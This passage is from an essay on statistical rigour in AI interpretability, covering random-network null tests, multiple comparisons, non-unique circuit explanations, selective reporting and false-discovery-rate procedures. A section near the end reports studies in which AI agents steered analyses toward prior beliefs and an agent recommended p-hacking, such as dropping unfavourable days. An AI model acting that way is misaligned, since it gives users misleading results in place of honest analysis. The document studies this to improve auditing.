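To test the training claim, researchers need a network that lacks what training supposedly added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes using such networks as a standard check. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The researchers deliberately used an analysis, common at the time, that did not correct for the number of places tested in the brain, and it found places whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations.

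The equivalent experiment in interpretability used BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. Researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some of these components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the layers also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove this result, because the random network does pass on information about which words a sentence contains. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also yield plausible features on random networks.

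The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the kind the researchers allow fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
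- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For instance, a paper shows that a probe can read a concept from a layer and reports that the network computes the concept.

Sorić's bound covers only part of the estimation error: the true nulls that reach significance by chance. The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch.

The proposed test compares a score, such as a probe's accuracy, with the scores from B randomized networks. The researcher runs the entire analysis again on each of them and counts how many, k, score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

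p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If 2 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is (2 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.03. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the probability of rejecting a true null at or below α for any number of random networks. That number limits only the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

A test that compares a trained network with n random networks can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), which is a problem for large searches. To keep the probability of any false discovery among 32,768 latents to at most 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0000015 for each latent, which would take at least 655,359 random networks. The test is more practical for a single claim about a layer or circuit. A team could also apply it to a whole search by comparing the best score in the trained network with the best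 score in each random one.

Appendix A of the paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 randomized networks.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Against a simple baseline | Against randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
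| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The input embeddings alone do far better than guessing | The final layers do better |

In the geography experiment, the authors randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. That figure fell to about 38% after the randomized layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomized ones, and clearly better by the end. So the trained layers add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

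BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, though not enough to be significant, and there were only 1,000 sentences. BERT represents each sentence with 768 numbers, so a probe trained on 900 sentences at a time can easily overfit, which might hide a real difference. The paper similarly warns that layers that fail the part-of-speech test may still contain that information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives passing through random layers.

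The choice of null therefore depends on what the paper claims to have found. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for concepts that vary over space and time inside networks trained to solve the equations of physical systems. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys its smoothness, so every smooth concept easily passed a shuffling test, whatever the network had learned. The study instead compared these networks with untrained ones and with ones trained on different equations. A concept that beats the untrained networks could come from training in general, but one that also beats the networks trained on other equations probably relates to the particular equation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) adds that some of the structure researchers find may come from their own expectations rather than from the data or the network.

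*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also answers several objections. One is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The authors reply that many improvements so far, such as restricting a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies introduced case by case. Another objection is that explanations are just descriptive statistics of the function a network computes. The authors accept this for questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs, but not for claims that a component carries out a particular step. A third objection, from pragmatists, is that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps with a practical task. The authors partly agree, but point out that a usefulness benchmark with no null and no estimate of uncertainty can also reward an explanation of nothing. This disagreement may be small in practice, since a good benchmark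 already compares a method with a simple alternative.

The authors exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. A large share of feature searches could qualify for this exemption. If a team publishes fifty latents as candidates for further study, it has made no claim that could be a false discovery, so Sorić's warning doesn't apply. But if the team names one of the latents a "deception feature" and concludes that the model uses it to deceive, that claim needs a test.

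### Why a correlation does not determine the effect of an intervention

Researchers usually find latents through correlations and then use them to change a model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that correlations, and any other statistic calculated only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, generally can't determine what effect using a latent this way will have.

One of their examples has two coordinates, which are equal on every prompt. The output is the value of the second coordinate, so changing only the first has no effect. But a regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, so a researcher would predict that raising that coordinate by 1 raises the output by 1. Nobody would notice the error on ordinary prompts, because the coordinates never differ there.

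The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a team has observed two prompts with activations a and b, and the model's output is F(x) for activations x. Choose a direction v at right angles to a − b, and consider a different function,

G(x) = F(x) + t · v·(x − a).

The added term is zero for both prompts, so F and G both fit everything the team has seen. But if the team steers by an amount ε along v, G's output changes by εt more than F's, and t can be any number. The same observations are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. With more prompts, the same is true of any direction outside the span of the differences between them. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside that span.

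A varied enough set of prompts might cover every direction, and then this proof wouldn't apply. A regression on one latent could still be wrong, because other latents that are often active at the same time may be affecting the output instead. Researchers with the model's weights can avoid the problem by calculating the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each activation.

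In the ablation tests, the linear probe's agreement rate was 17 to 35%, compared with 91 to 97% for gradients. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for a latent that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement. A separate analysis of steering gives a better idea of how often a correlation has the wrong sign. The probe's coefficient and the gradient effect had opposite signs in 27 (19%) of the 141 cases in which both were significantly different from zero.

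The correlations were also a poor guide to which latents matter most. Guo and colleagues scored the importance of latents from activations and outputs in 28 combinations of a model and a task. The highest-scoring latent also had the largest response to steering in only four of them, while choosing at random would have succeeded in about three. The gradient identified the right latent in all 28, though on the same prompts and for fairly small changes. When they steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient identified the right latent in only five.

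A claim about a latent's effect needs to specify the intervention, including its strength. "Steering with this latent makes the model more positive" may be true at a low steering strength and false at a high one. Testing only whether the latent's activation correlates with positive text doesn't give an error rate for either version of the claim.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

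They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, from two algorithms for XOR to neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They checked each match by using activation patching to test whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

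As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Even some untrained networks, which computed a logic gate by chance, had several explanations.

These counts make the explanations look more different than they are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, but these use only six different ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0 and 1. Interpretations that share a division differ only in the name of a gate. For example, a neuron may be an OR gate under one interpretation and copy its first input under another, and the only combination of inputs that would distinguish them never occurs. But with six incompatible accounts of the circuit, a researcher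 still can't say which algorithm it uses.

It is hard to know how far this applies to language models, because nobody can test every circuit in one. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem doesn't disappear as soon as networks grow. But networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks, which might limit the number of explanations for each. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scales should show why.

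Some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, A alone still produces the right output, so a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. The same is true of a circuit containing only B, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size. But a researcher who ablates only A in the full network will see no change, because B still produces the right output, and might conclude that A does nothing.

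The researcher can instead set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large network, however, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

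Whether an explanation is false when several others fit equally well depends on what the paper claims. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself, so a paper that claims only this makes no false discoveries. If the network has one real mechanism and it is among the 85, then calling a circuit "the mechanism" is false in 84 cases, and perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which one is true. The claim that no other circuit would work is false for all 85. Méloux and colleagues quote several papers that describe finding "the circuit" for a task, as a sign that researchers assume there is only one. The wording is weak evidence of what the researchers believed, but readers may well take it to mean that no other circuit exists.

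Some philosophers and researchers don't think an explanation needs to be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same experimental results. This defence works less well when two circuits predict different results for an untried intervention, because at most one prediction can be correct. A realist, who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm, needs evidence that singles it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that papers report all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one.

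Sorić's formula can't bound false mechanism claims of this kind. The null hypothesis here is that a rival explanation fits equally well, and a perfect circuit passes the accuracy test whether or not it has a rival. For perfect circuits, α is therefore 1 and the formula divides by zero. Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't change this. The team has to find an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

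## What changes when a paper reports only some of what its search found

A reader needs the total numbers of tests and discoveries to calculate Sorić's bound, even if a paper tests the right null hypothesis for its claim. Papers about large searches often describe only a small part of their tests or discoveries. In Benjamini's example from genetics, researchers scanned 400,000 locations in four studies and made detailed inferences about fewer than a dozen. He calls this selective inference, and warns that highlighting only the significant findings can change the meaning of their p-values and confidence intervals. How much the meaning changes depends on how the researchers chose what to highlight.

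### Reporting the strongest results

Suppose a team tests 32,768 latents at α = 0.05 and reports ten of them. If we use the number reported as the number of discoveries, αm/r is about 164, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The same problem arose with the twenty features in the earlier example.

If the ten latents have the smallest p-values, we can correct the calculation by setting α to the tenth smallest p-value. If that value is 10^−6, 32,768 true nulls would produce about 0.03 false discoveries on average, so the ratio is 0.03/10, or about 0.3%. If every null were true and the tests were independent, the tenth smallest p-value would be around 0.0003, or 300 times larger than 10^−6. Readers can make this correction only if the paper gives m and the tenth smallest p-value.

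The p-values also have to be accurate when they are this small. Shuffling labels has the same limit as comparing with random networks, so a team would need about a million shuffles to reach 10^−6. A team that uses a formula instead relies on the formula's assumptions holding far out in the tail of the distribution, where they are hardest to check.

The 0.3% is an estimate and comes with no guarantee, because the team took the cut-off from the data. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, derive a limit that holds wherever a researcher decides to stop in the ranked list. If the p-values of the true nulls are independent, then with 95% confidence the number of false discoveries among the top k is at most

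2.16 · (1 + m · p_k), rounded down,

where p_k is the kth smallest p-value. For the ten latents this gives two, or 20% of the list. It is much higher than 0.3% because it allows for bad luck and for every possible stopping point. The difference is smaller for longer lists. If the team reported 500 latents with p-values up to 0.0005, the estimate would be 3.3% and the limit 7.4%.

Teams often move the cut-off after seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the example of a scientist who tests 100 hypotheses using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit, gets only two rejections, and raises the limit to 10% to get more. The procedure's guarantee holds only if the scientist fixes the limit in advance. An interpretability team does something similar when it extends its "top 20" to a "top 50" because the first 20 were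 uninteresting.

### Reporting the results that make sense

Many teams report the latents whose theme they can describe, rather than a strict top ten. Suppose 2,000 latents pass a test, and 1,500 of them are false discoveries. The table shows what ends up in the paper under three filters.

| Real discoveries kept | False discoveries kept | Real ones in the paper | False ones in the paper | False share |
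|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| 10% | 1% | 50 | 15 | 23% |
| 5% | 10% | 25 | 150 | 86% |

The full list is the same in every row. In the earlier example with 2,000 discoveries at α = 0.05, Sorić's bound for the full list was 81%. The false share in the last row is higher, so the bound for a full list doesn't necessarily hold for a subset that someone has picked by reading.

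The filter divides the ratio of false to real discoveries by how many times as often it keeps real ones. The full list has three false discoveries for every real one, so a filter that keeps real discoveries ten times as often as false ones lowers the ratio to 0.3. To get the false share of reported discoveries down to 10%, the filter would have to keep real discoveries 27 times as often as false ones.

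The problem remains even when a smaller share of the discoveries is false. If only 5% of the 2,000 discoveries were false, that would still be 100, and a team that names ten latents could pick all ten from those 100. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a researcher knows with 90% confidence that at most 3 of the top 15 rejections are false but is interested in 3 particular ones. Those 3 could be the false ones, so the researcher has learned nothing about them.

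It is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to real interpretability papers. A latent's theme comes from the texts that activate it, so the theme can be clear even if the latent passed the test by luck. For example, a latent that responds to recipes might correlate with positive reviews by chance in one set of prompts. A filter that requires only a clear theme could therefore be close to neutral, as in the first row. A filter that requires a theme related to the label, such as praise or disappointment, probably favours real discoveries. But if the real effects belong mostly to latents that respond to a mixture of things and are therefore hard to describe, requiring clear themes would favour false discoveries. Readers may also see sentiment in ambiguous texts because they know the latent passed a sentiment test, which would make the filter less useful.

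*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how well one automatic filter works. The study trained autoencoders on four layers of small Pythia models and paired each latent with the next word, or part of a word, that was most over-represented when the latent was active. The filter selected the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation at each layer. The study then removed each latent's contribution on separate texts and checked whether the model's predictions of the paired word worsened more than its predictions of other words. This test supported 45% of the selected latents, ranging from 24% to 58% between layers, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The filter was therefore very informative, but more than half of the latents it selected were unsupported. Some of these may have had real effects that were too small for the test to detect,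 so 55% is not an estimate of the share that were false.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives a theorem about selecting from the discoveries a procedure has produced. If the tests are independent and users pick their most important discoveries without regard to the p-values, the false discovery rate of the selection stays below the original limit. This holds only if the choice is also unrelated to which discoveries are real. The filter in the last row of the table doesn't use p-values, but it still raises the share of false discoveries.

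Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, warn that a subset picked from a list of discoveries can exceed the false discovery rate limit that the full list satisfied. Katsevich and Ramdas mention researchers who drop rejections that don't fit their scientific expectations, which may leave too many false positives in the rest. Goeman and Solari still regard the freedom to choose as an important part of generating hypotheses. A researcher might, for example, skip the top-ranked hypothesis because the second, third and fourth share a theme. Their method therefore reverses the usual order by letting the researcher pick any subset and then giving an upper limit on the number of false discoveries in it. The limits hold for all subsets at once, so the researcher can look at the data before choosing.

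A limit on the proportion of false findings in a long list may be of little use for a small subset of it. Katsevich and Ramdas reanalysed a search for genetic regions associated with platelet count in a database of half a million people. The original analysis found 1,460 regions with a false discovery rate limit of 10%. The reanalysis showed with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the top 813 were false, which allows for 81 false ones. Ten regions picked from the 813 for their biological interest could therefore all be false. Among the top 270, however, at most four were false, so at most four of any ten picked from them could be false. An interpretability team choosing latents by their meaning would likewise do better to choose from a short list of very strong results.

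### Tests that the paper leaves out

Suppose a paper reports 20 discoveries at α = 0.001. If the team tested 1,000 candidates, Sorić's bound is 5%. If it tested 5,000, the bound is 25%, and if it tested 20,000, the bound is 100%. A team can easily go from 1,000 tests to 20,000 without noticing by running the same 1,000-candidate search on five layers, with two sets of prompts and two ways of scoring.

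The 100% figure assumes that the other 19,000 tests found nothing. If they produced discoveries at the same rate as the reported tests, the 20,000 tests would yield 400 discoveries, and the bound would be 5% again. A reader therefore needs to know how many discoveries went unreported, as well as how many tests. Leaving out searches makes a paper look more reliable than it is if those searches failed, but not if they worked as well as the reported ones.

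The team could also keep a latent if it passes under any of the 20 combinations. If the 20 results were independent, a true null would have about a 2% chance of passing at least once, instead of 0.1%. The 1,000 candidates could then produce about 20 false discoveries, as many discoveries as the paper reports in total. In practice the combinations share prompts or activations, so the chance is between 0.1% and 2%, and the paper usually doesn't contain enough information to estimate it more precisely.

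A try here is any analysis whose result could have been reported in the paper as a discovery. Analyses that use a different layer, random seed, prompt, metric or threshold count as tries, as do those that use an autoencoder of another size or a different ablation method. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists similar choices in experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, where researchers can vary the prompt, the model, the randomness of its answers, the seed and the way they parse the output. It notes that publications typically report one combination of these choices, and that low costs can make searching through combinations routine and largely invisible.

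Some choices add much more to a search than others. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of settings for circuit discovery on GPT-2 small. All used one task, in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The settings were the discovery objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts used for comparison, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed, and every option came from a published implementation. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

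Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements in 73% of cases. When all analysts used the same metric, this fell to 59%. Using the same seed made almost no difference, but the seed in this study only determined the sample of prompts. Training a new autoencoder from another seed would change the candidates and could matter much more.

About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers, 44% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. Suppose a team wanted to find a circuit in the late layers and chose settings at random from the combinations that produce a circuit. It would have an 82% chance of succeeding within three tries. If it wanted one in the middle layers, the least common result, it would have a 51% chance within eight tries. Its paper could describe the successful combination accurately, and every setting in it would be defensible.

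Among Mahale's circuits of the same size, the layer part of the statement differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the results don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the circuits came from a single metric because the others often produced none. Even so, it is a reason to ask for the number of settings a team tried, as well as the number of components.

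Checking the results repeatedly also adds tries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes researchers who check their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions before deciding whether to continue. Suppose a team tests for an effect at α = 0.05 after each fifth of its planned data and stops as soon as the result is significant. A true null then has about a 14% chance of passing. In the earlier example of 250 discoveries in 1,000 tests, replacing 0.05 with 0.14 raises Sorić's bound from 16% to about 50%, even though m and r are both correct.

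### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Selection also inflates the reported effects. The highest of 1,000 independent scores that are pure noise averages about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 32,768 averages about 4.1. If a team measures the correlation between each of 1,000 latents and a label on 100 prompts, and none of the latents is related to the label, the highest correlation will be about 0.32. On new prompts, the same latent's correlation will average zero.

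The problem, known as the winner's curse, also occurs when the effects are real. If each of the 1,000 candidates had a true effect equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the best score would average 4.2 standard deviations, more than four times the true effect.

Confidence intervals calculated in the usual way don't help. Suppose 1,000 true effects are all zero. About 950 of their 95% confidence intervals will include zero and about 50 won't. If the team reports only those 50, every interval in the paper is wrong. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add that some corrected intervals are right 95% of the time only on average over all the winners a search might produce, and may be right less often for the winner it did produce. A paper about one particular latent needs intervals that are right 95% of the time when the search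 picks that latent.

Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this in 2009. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. Measurement error should keep such correlations lower. Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and imaging measures rarely above 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of at most about √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.74.

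A scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the articles often didn't explain how the researchers had chosen which voxels to report. Vul and colleagues therefore wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated the correlation for each voxel separately, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. One study in the sample reported a correlation of 0.88 from 13 people. With 13 people, the highest correlation among only 1,000 independent voxels of pure noise would average almost 0.8. A correlation of this size can therefore be weak evidence after a search, though the study may still have found a real effect.

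Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the general problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They defined "double dipping" as using the same data for selection and analysis when the final statistic isn't independent of the selection. According to the journalist Sharon Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they found that 57 of 134 imaging papers (42%) published in five leading journals in one year had done this at least once.

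Circular analysis can also distort a comparison that the researchers didn't use for selection. The website of the MRC CBU, a British brain research unit, shows a simulation with four conditions, A to D. The simulation selects a brain region where activity is higher in A than in D. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the measured difference in the selected region is significant at p < 0.01. The selection favours voxels in which noise raised the activity in A, and the same noise makes A look higher than B. The false difference disappears when separate data are used to select the region. The same could happen to a team that selects latents by comparing positive with negative reviews, then compares the same positive reviews with neutral ones.

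Even dividing candidates into groups can be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons after an intervention and then split the neurons by their activity beforehand. Activity now appears to increase in the neurons that started low. But some of them were low only by chance, and their next measurement will tend to be closer to normal even without the intervention. An interpretability team could make the same mistake if it grouped latents by their activity before additional training, then compared each group's activity afterwards on different prompts.

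Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the imaging correlations were much too high but disagreed about the main cause. He blamed small samples combined with very strict thresholds. With few participants, only a greatly exaggerated estimate can pass such a threshold. This matters for interpretability because prompts are usually cheaper than brain scans, so samples can be larger. With 4,096 prompts instead of 100, the best of 1,000 noise latents would have a correlation of only about 0.05. A strong correlation from thousands of varied prompts is therefore unlikely to result from this kind of selection alone.

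A network also gives the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, provided researchers run it the same way, while a person's brain activity varies from scan to scan. The noise in an interpretability study comes mainly from the choice of prompts. If a team claims only that a latent had the largest effect on its 100 prompts, there may be no winner's curse. The problem arises when the team generalizes to film reviews in general or to the model's behaviour as a whole, as most researchers presumably want to.

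Nobody seems to have repeated Kriegeskorte and colleagues' count for interpretability papers, so we don't know how common circular analysis is in the field. Asiaee warns that uncorrected confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many components or circuits and pick the best-looking result. His experiments include five circuits that restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of a behaviour in GPT-2 small. With 2,000 tests for each circuit, the simpler of his two methods gave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, too large to show that the highest-scoring circuit was the best. The more sensitive method reduced the margin to about half a point.

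Some interpretability researchers choose latents on one set of data and test them on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and a different 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used separate data for training the autoencoder, labelling the latents and testing them. In both cases, chance patterns in the data used for selection don't inflate the reported effects of the selected latents.

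### Searches run by AI agents

An analyst's time used to be one limit on the number of tries, but AI agents that write and run code weaken it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset, a research question and a short statement of prior belief, such as a positive or negative view of immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for a particular result.

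Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach different conclusions. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The gap was almost zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes to welfare, a gap of 0.008 remained, down from 0.020.

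A reader of the final reports would have had trouble detecting this selective reporting. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts found none in 78%. The reviewers judged each analysis from a summary like one in a published paper, which doesn't mention the other 99 analyses.

Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. At that price, going from 1,000 tries to 20,000 would cost a little over $300. These were statistical models of survey data. Experiments that run a large language model thousands of times would cost more, but the cost of an analyst's time is falling for both kinds of work.

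*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a weaker effect despite a more demanding instruction, which told agents to select, from the defensible approaches, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for another, and the confidence intervals overlapped. However, the second agent counted a hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study had ten rounds of feedback, which may explain part of the difference because it gave them more opportunity to adjust the analysis after seeing results.

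Agents can also search for a significant result at a user's request. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a system that helps staff analyse online experiments. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. In some sessions the agent recommended such methods, including removing data from unfavourable days. The team behind the system now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.

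Such an audit is possible because an agent's log can contain every analysis the agent tries and discards, which human researchers rarely write down in full. Miao and colleagues conclude that AI makes the possible analyses "easier to search, but also easier to audit". For an interpretability paper, a complete log would supply the numbers of tests and discoveries that Sorić's bound needs, including those the paper leaves out. It would also show whether the team set its threshold before or after seeing the scores.

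Miao and colleagues use the logs to calculate an m-value, the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the statistically significant results that human teams had reported about immigration, 40% were in the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. The human teams therefore seem to have reported unusually extreme analyses. But the m-value depends on which agents and instructions produced the comparison. It also isn't an error rate, because a wrong result can look typical if most of the analyses share the same mistake.

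A log also covers only the runs that someone keeps. A user could start ten agents and publish the log of the one that found the most. A log with 20,000 entries also doesn't represent 20,000 independent tests, because many will be small variations on the same analysis. Agents have one advantage over human teams, which is that they can repeat a search without remembering what they saw the first time. A researcher can give fresh agents the same instructions and a dataset with shuffled labels, as Miao and colleagues did with their scrambled data, and count how many discoveries the whole search produces when there is nothing to find. At Miao and colleagues' price, 100 such repetitions would cost about $170.

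## Methods that keep the error rate known after a large search

A team that records its whole search can limit the share of false discoveries in advance, rather than only calculate Sorić's bound afterwards. Statisticians have developed procedures for this, and interpretability researchers have begun to use several of them. Each procedure's guarantee depends on assumptions that features and circuits may not meet.

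### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure needs m p-values and a limit q on the false discovery rate, such as 5%.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the ith smallest p-value with i·q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is no larger than i·q/m. Reject that null and every null with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to the clinical trial with fifteen outcomes. The table shows the ten smallest p-values. The other five are all above 0.4.

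| Rank i | p-value | i · 0.05/15 | αm/r if α equals this p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.95% |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 3.56% |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 6.03% |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 6.95% |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | 6.39% |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | 6.45% |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | 7.65% |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0333 | 48.60% |

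The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the procedure makes four discoveries. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, which was the trial's most important claim. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It keeps only the first three, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding.

The procedure turns Sorić's warning into a rule by limiting αm/r, shown in the last column. Setting α between two p-values would raise αm/r without adding a discovery, so only the p-values need to be considered as cut-offs. The procedure picks the one that gives the most discoveries while keeping αm/r within the limit. That is the fourth row for a limit of 5%, and it would be the eighth for a limit of 6.5%, even though the ratio is above 6.5% in the sixth row.

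If the p-values of the true nulls are independent of each other and of the remaining p-values, the false discovery rate is at most q·m0/m. The cut-off adapts to the number of real effects. With 32,768 latents and a limit of 10%, a list of 20 discoveries requires p-values below about 0.00006, while a list of 2,000 requires only that they be below about 0.006. This makes the procedure more sensitive than the Bonferroni correction. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 real effects of various strengths, it detected 65% of them, compared with 42% for the Bonferroni correction.

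Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for latents. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee also holds under a particular kind of positive dependence. But an autoencoder's sparsity penalty can make one latent less likely to be active when another is, which may produce negative dependence as well. A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence by dividing the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 32,768 latents this sum is about 11, so a team that wants a limit of 10% has to run the procedure at 0.9%.

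The limit also applies only to the null hypothesis the team tested. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select latents for each of their tasks, including the 39 for the prompt about Turkey. Their tests measured association between a latent's activity and the model's output. The median response they calculated for steering with the selected latents was only 3 to 5% as large as a linear probe's coefficient implied. A list can therefore stay within its limit even if most of its latents have little effect on the output.

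### Testing the candidates on new prompts

A team can also search however it likes and then test a short list on new data. Suppose it tries several layers and scores on one set of prompts and chooses 100 of the 32,768 latents. It then writes down the 100 latents, the expected direction of each effect, the score and the level α, and tests each latent once on unused prompts. If 60 pass at α = 0.05, Sorić's bound is (100/60 − 1) · 0.05/0.95, or 3.5%.

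The search size is now 100, because the new prompts played no part in choosing the candidates. A true null has a 5% chance of passing, even if an AI agent tried thousands of analyses before selecting it. If all 100 nulls were true, independent tests would produce ten or more false discoveries only about 3% of the time. If 60 candidates pass, they are therefore unlikely to include more than nine false discoveries.

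Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for the test, and the team never tests real effects that missed the first cut. The protection also weakens if the team uses the second set of prompts repeatedly. If it adjusts its score after seeing the results and tests again, a true null gets another chance to pass. After ten rounds with independent results, a true null would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. The chance would usually be lower if the rounds shared the same prompts, but the team wouldn't know by how much.

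Prompts from the same template may not count as new data. Researchers often produce thousands of prompts by inserting different names or nouns into a few template sentences. If they split these prompts at random, both halves contain the same templates. A latent that responds to a phrase in one template will pass the test in both halves, and the second test will confirm only that the latent responds to that template.

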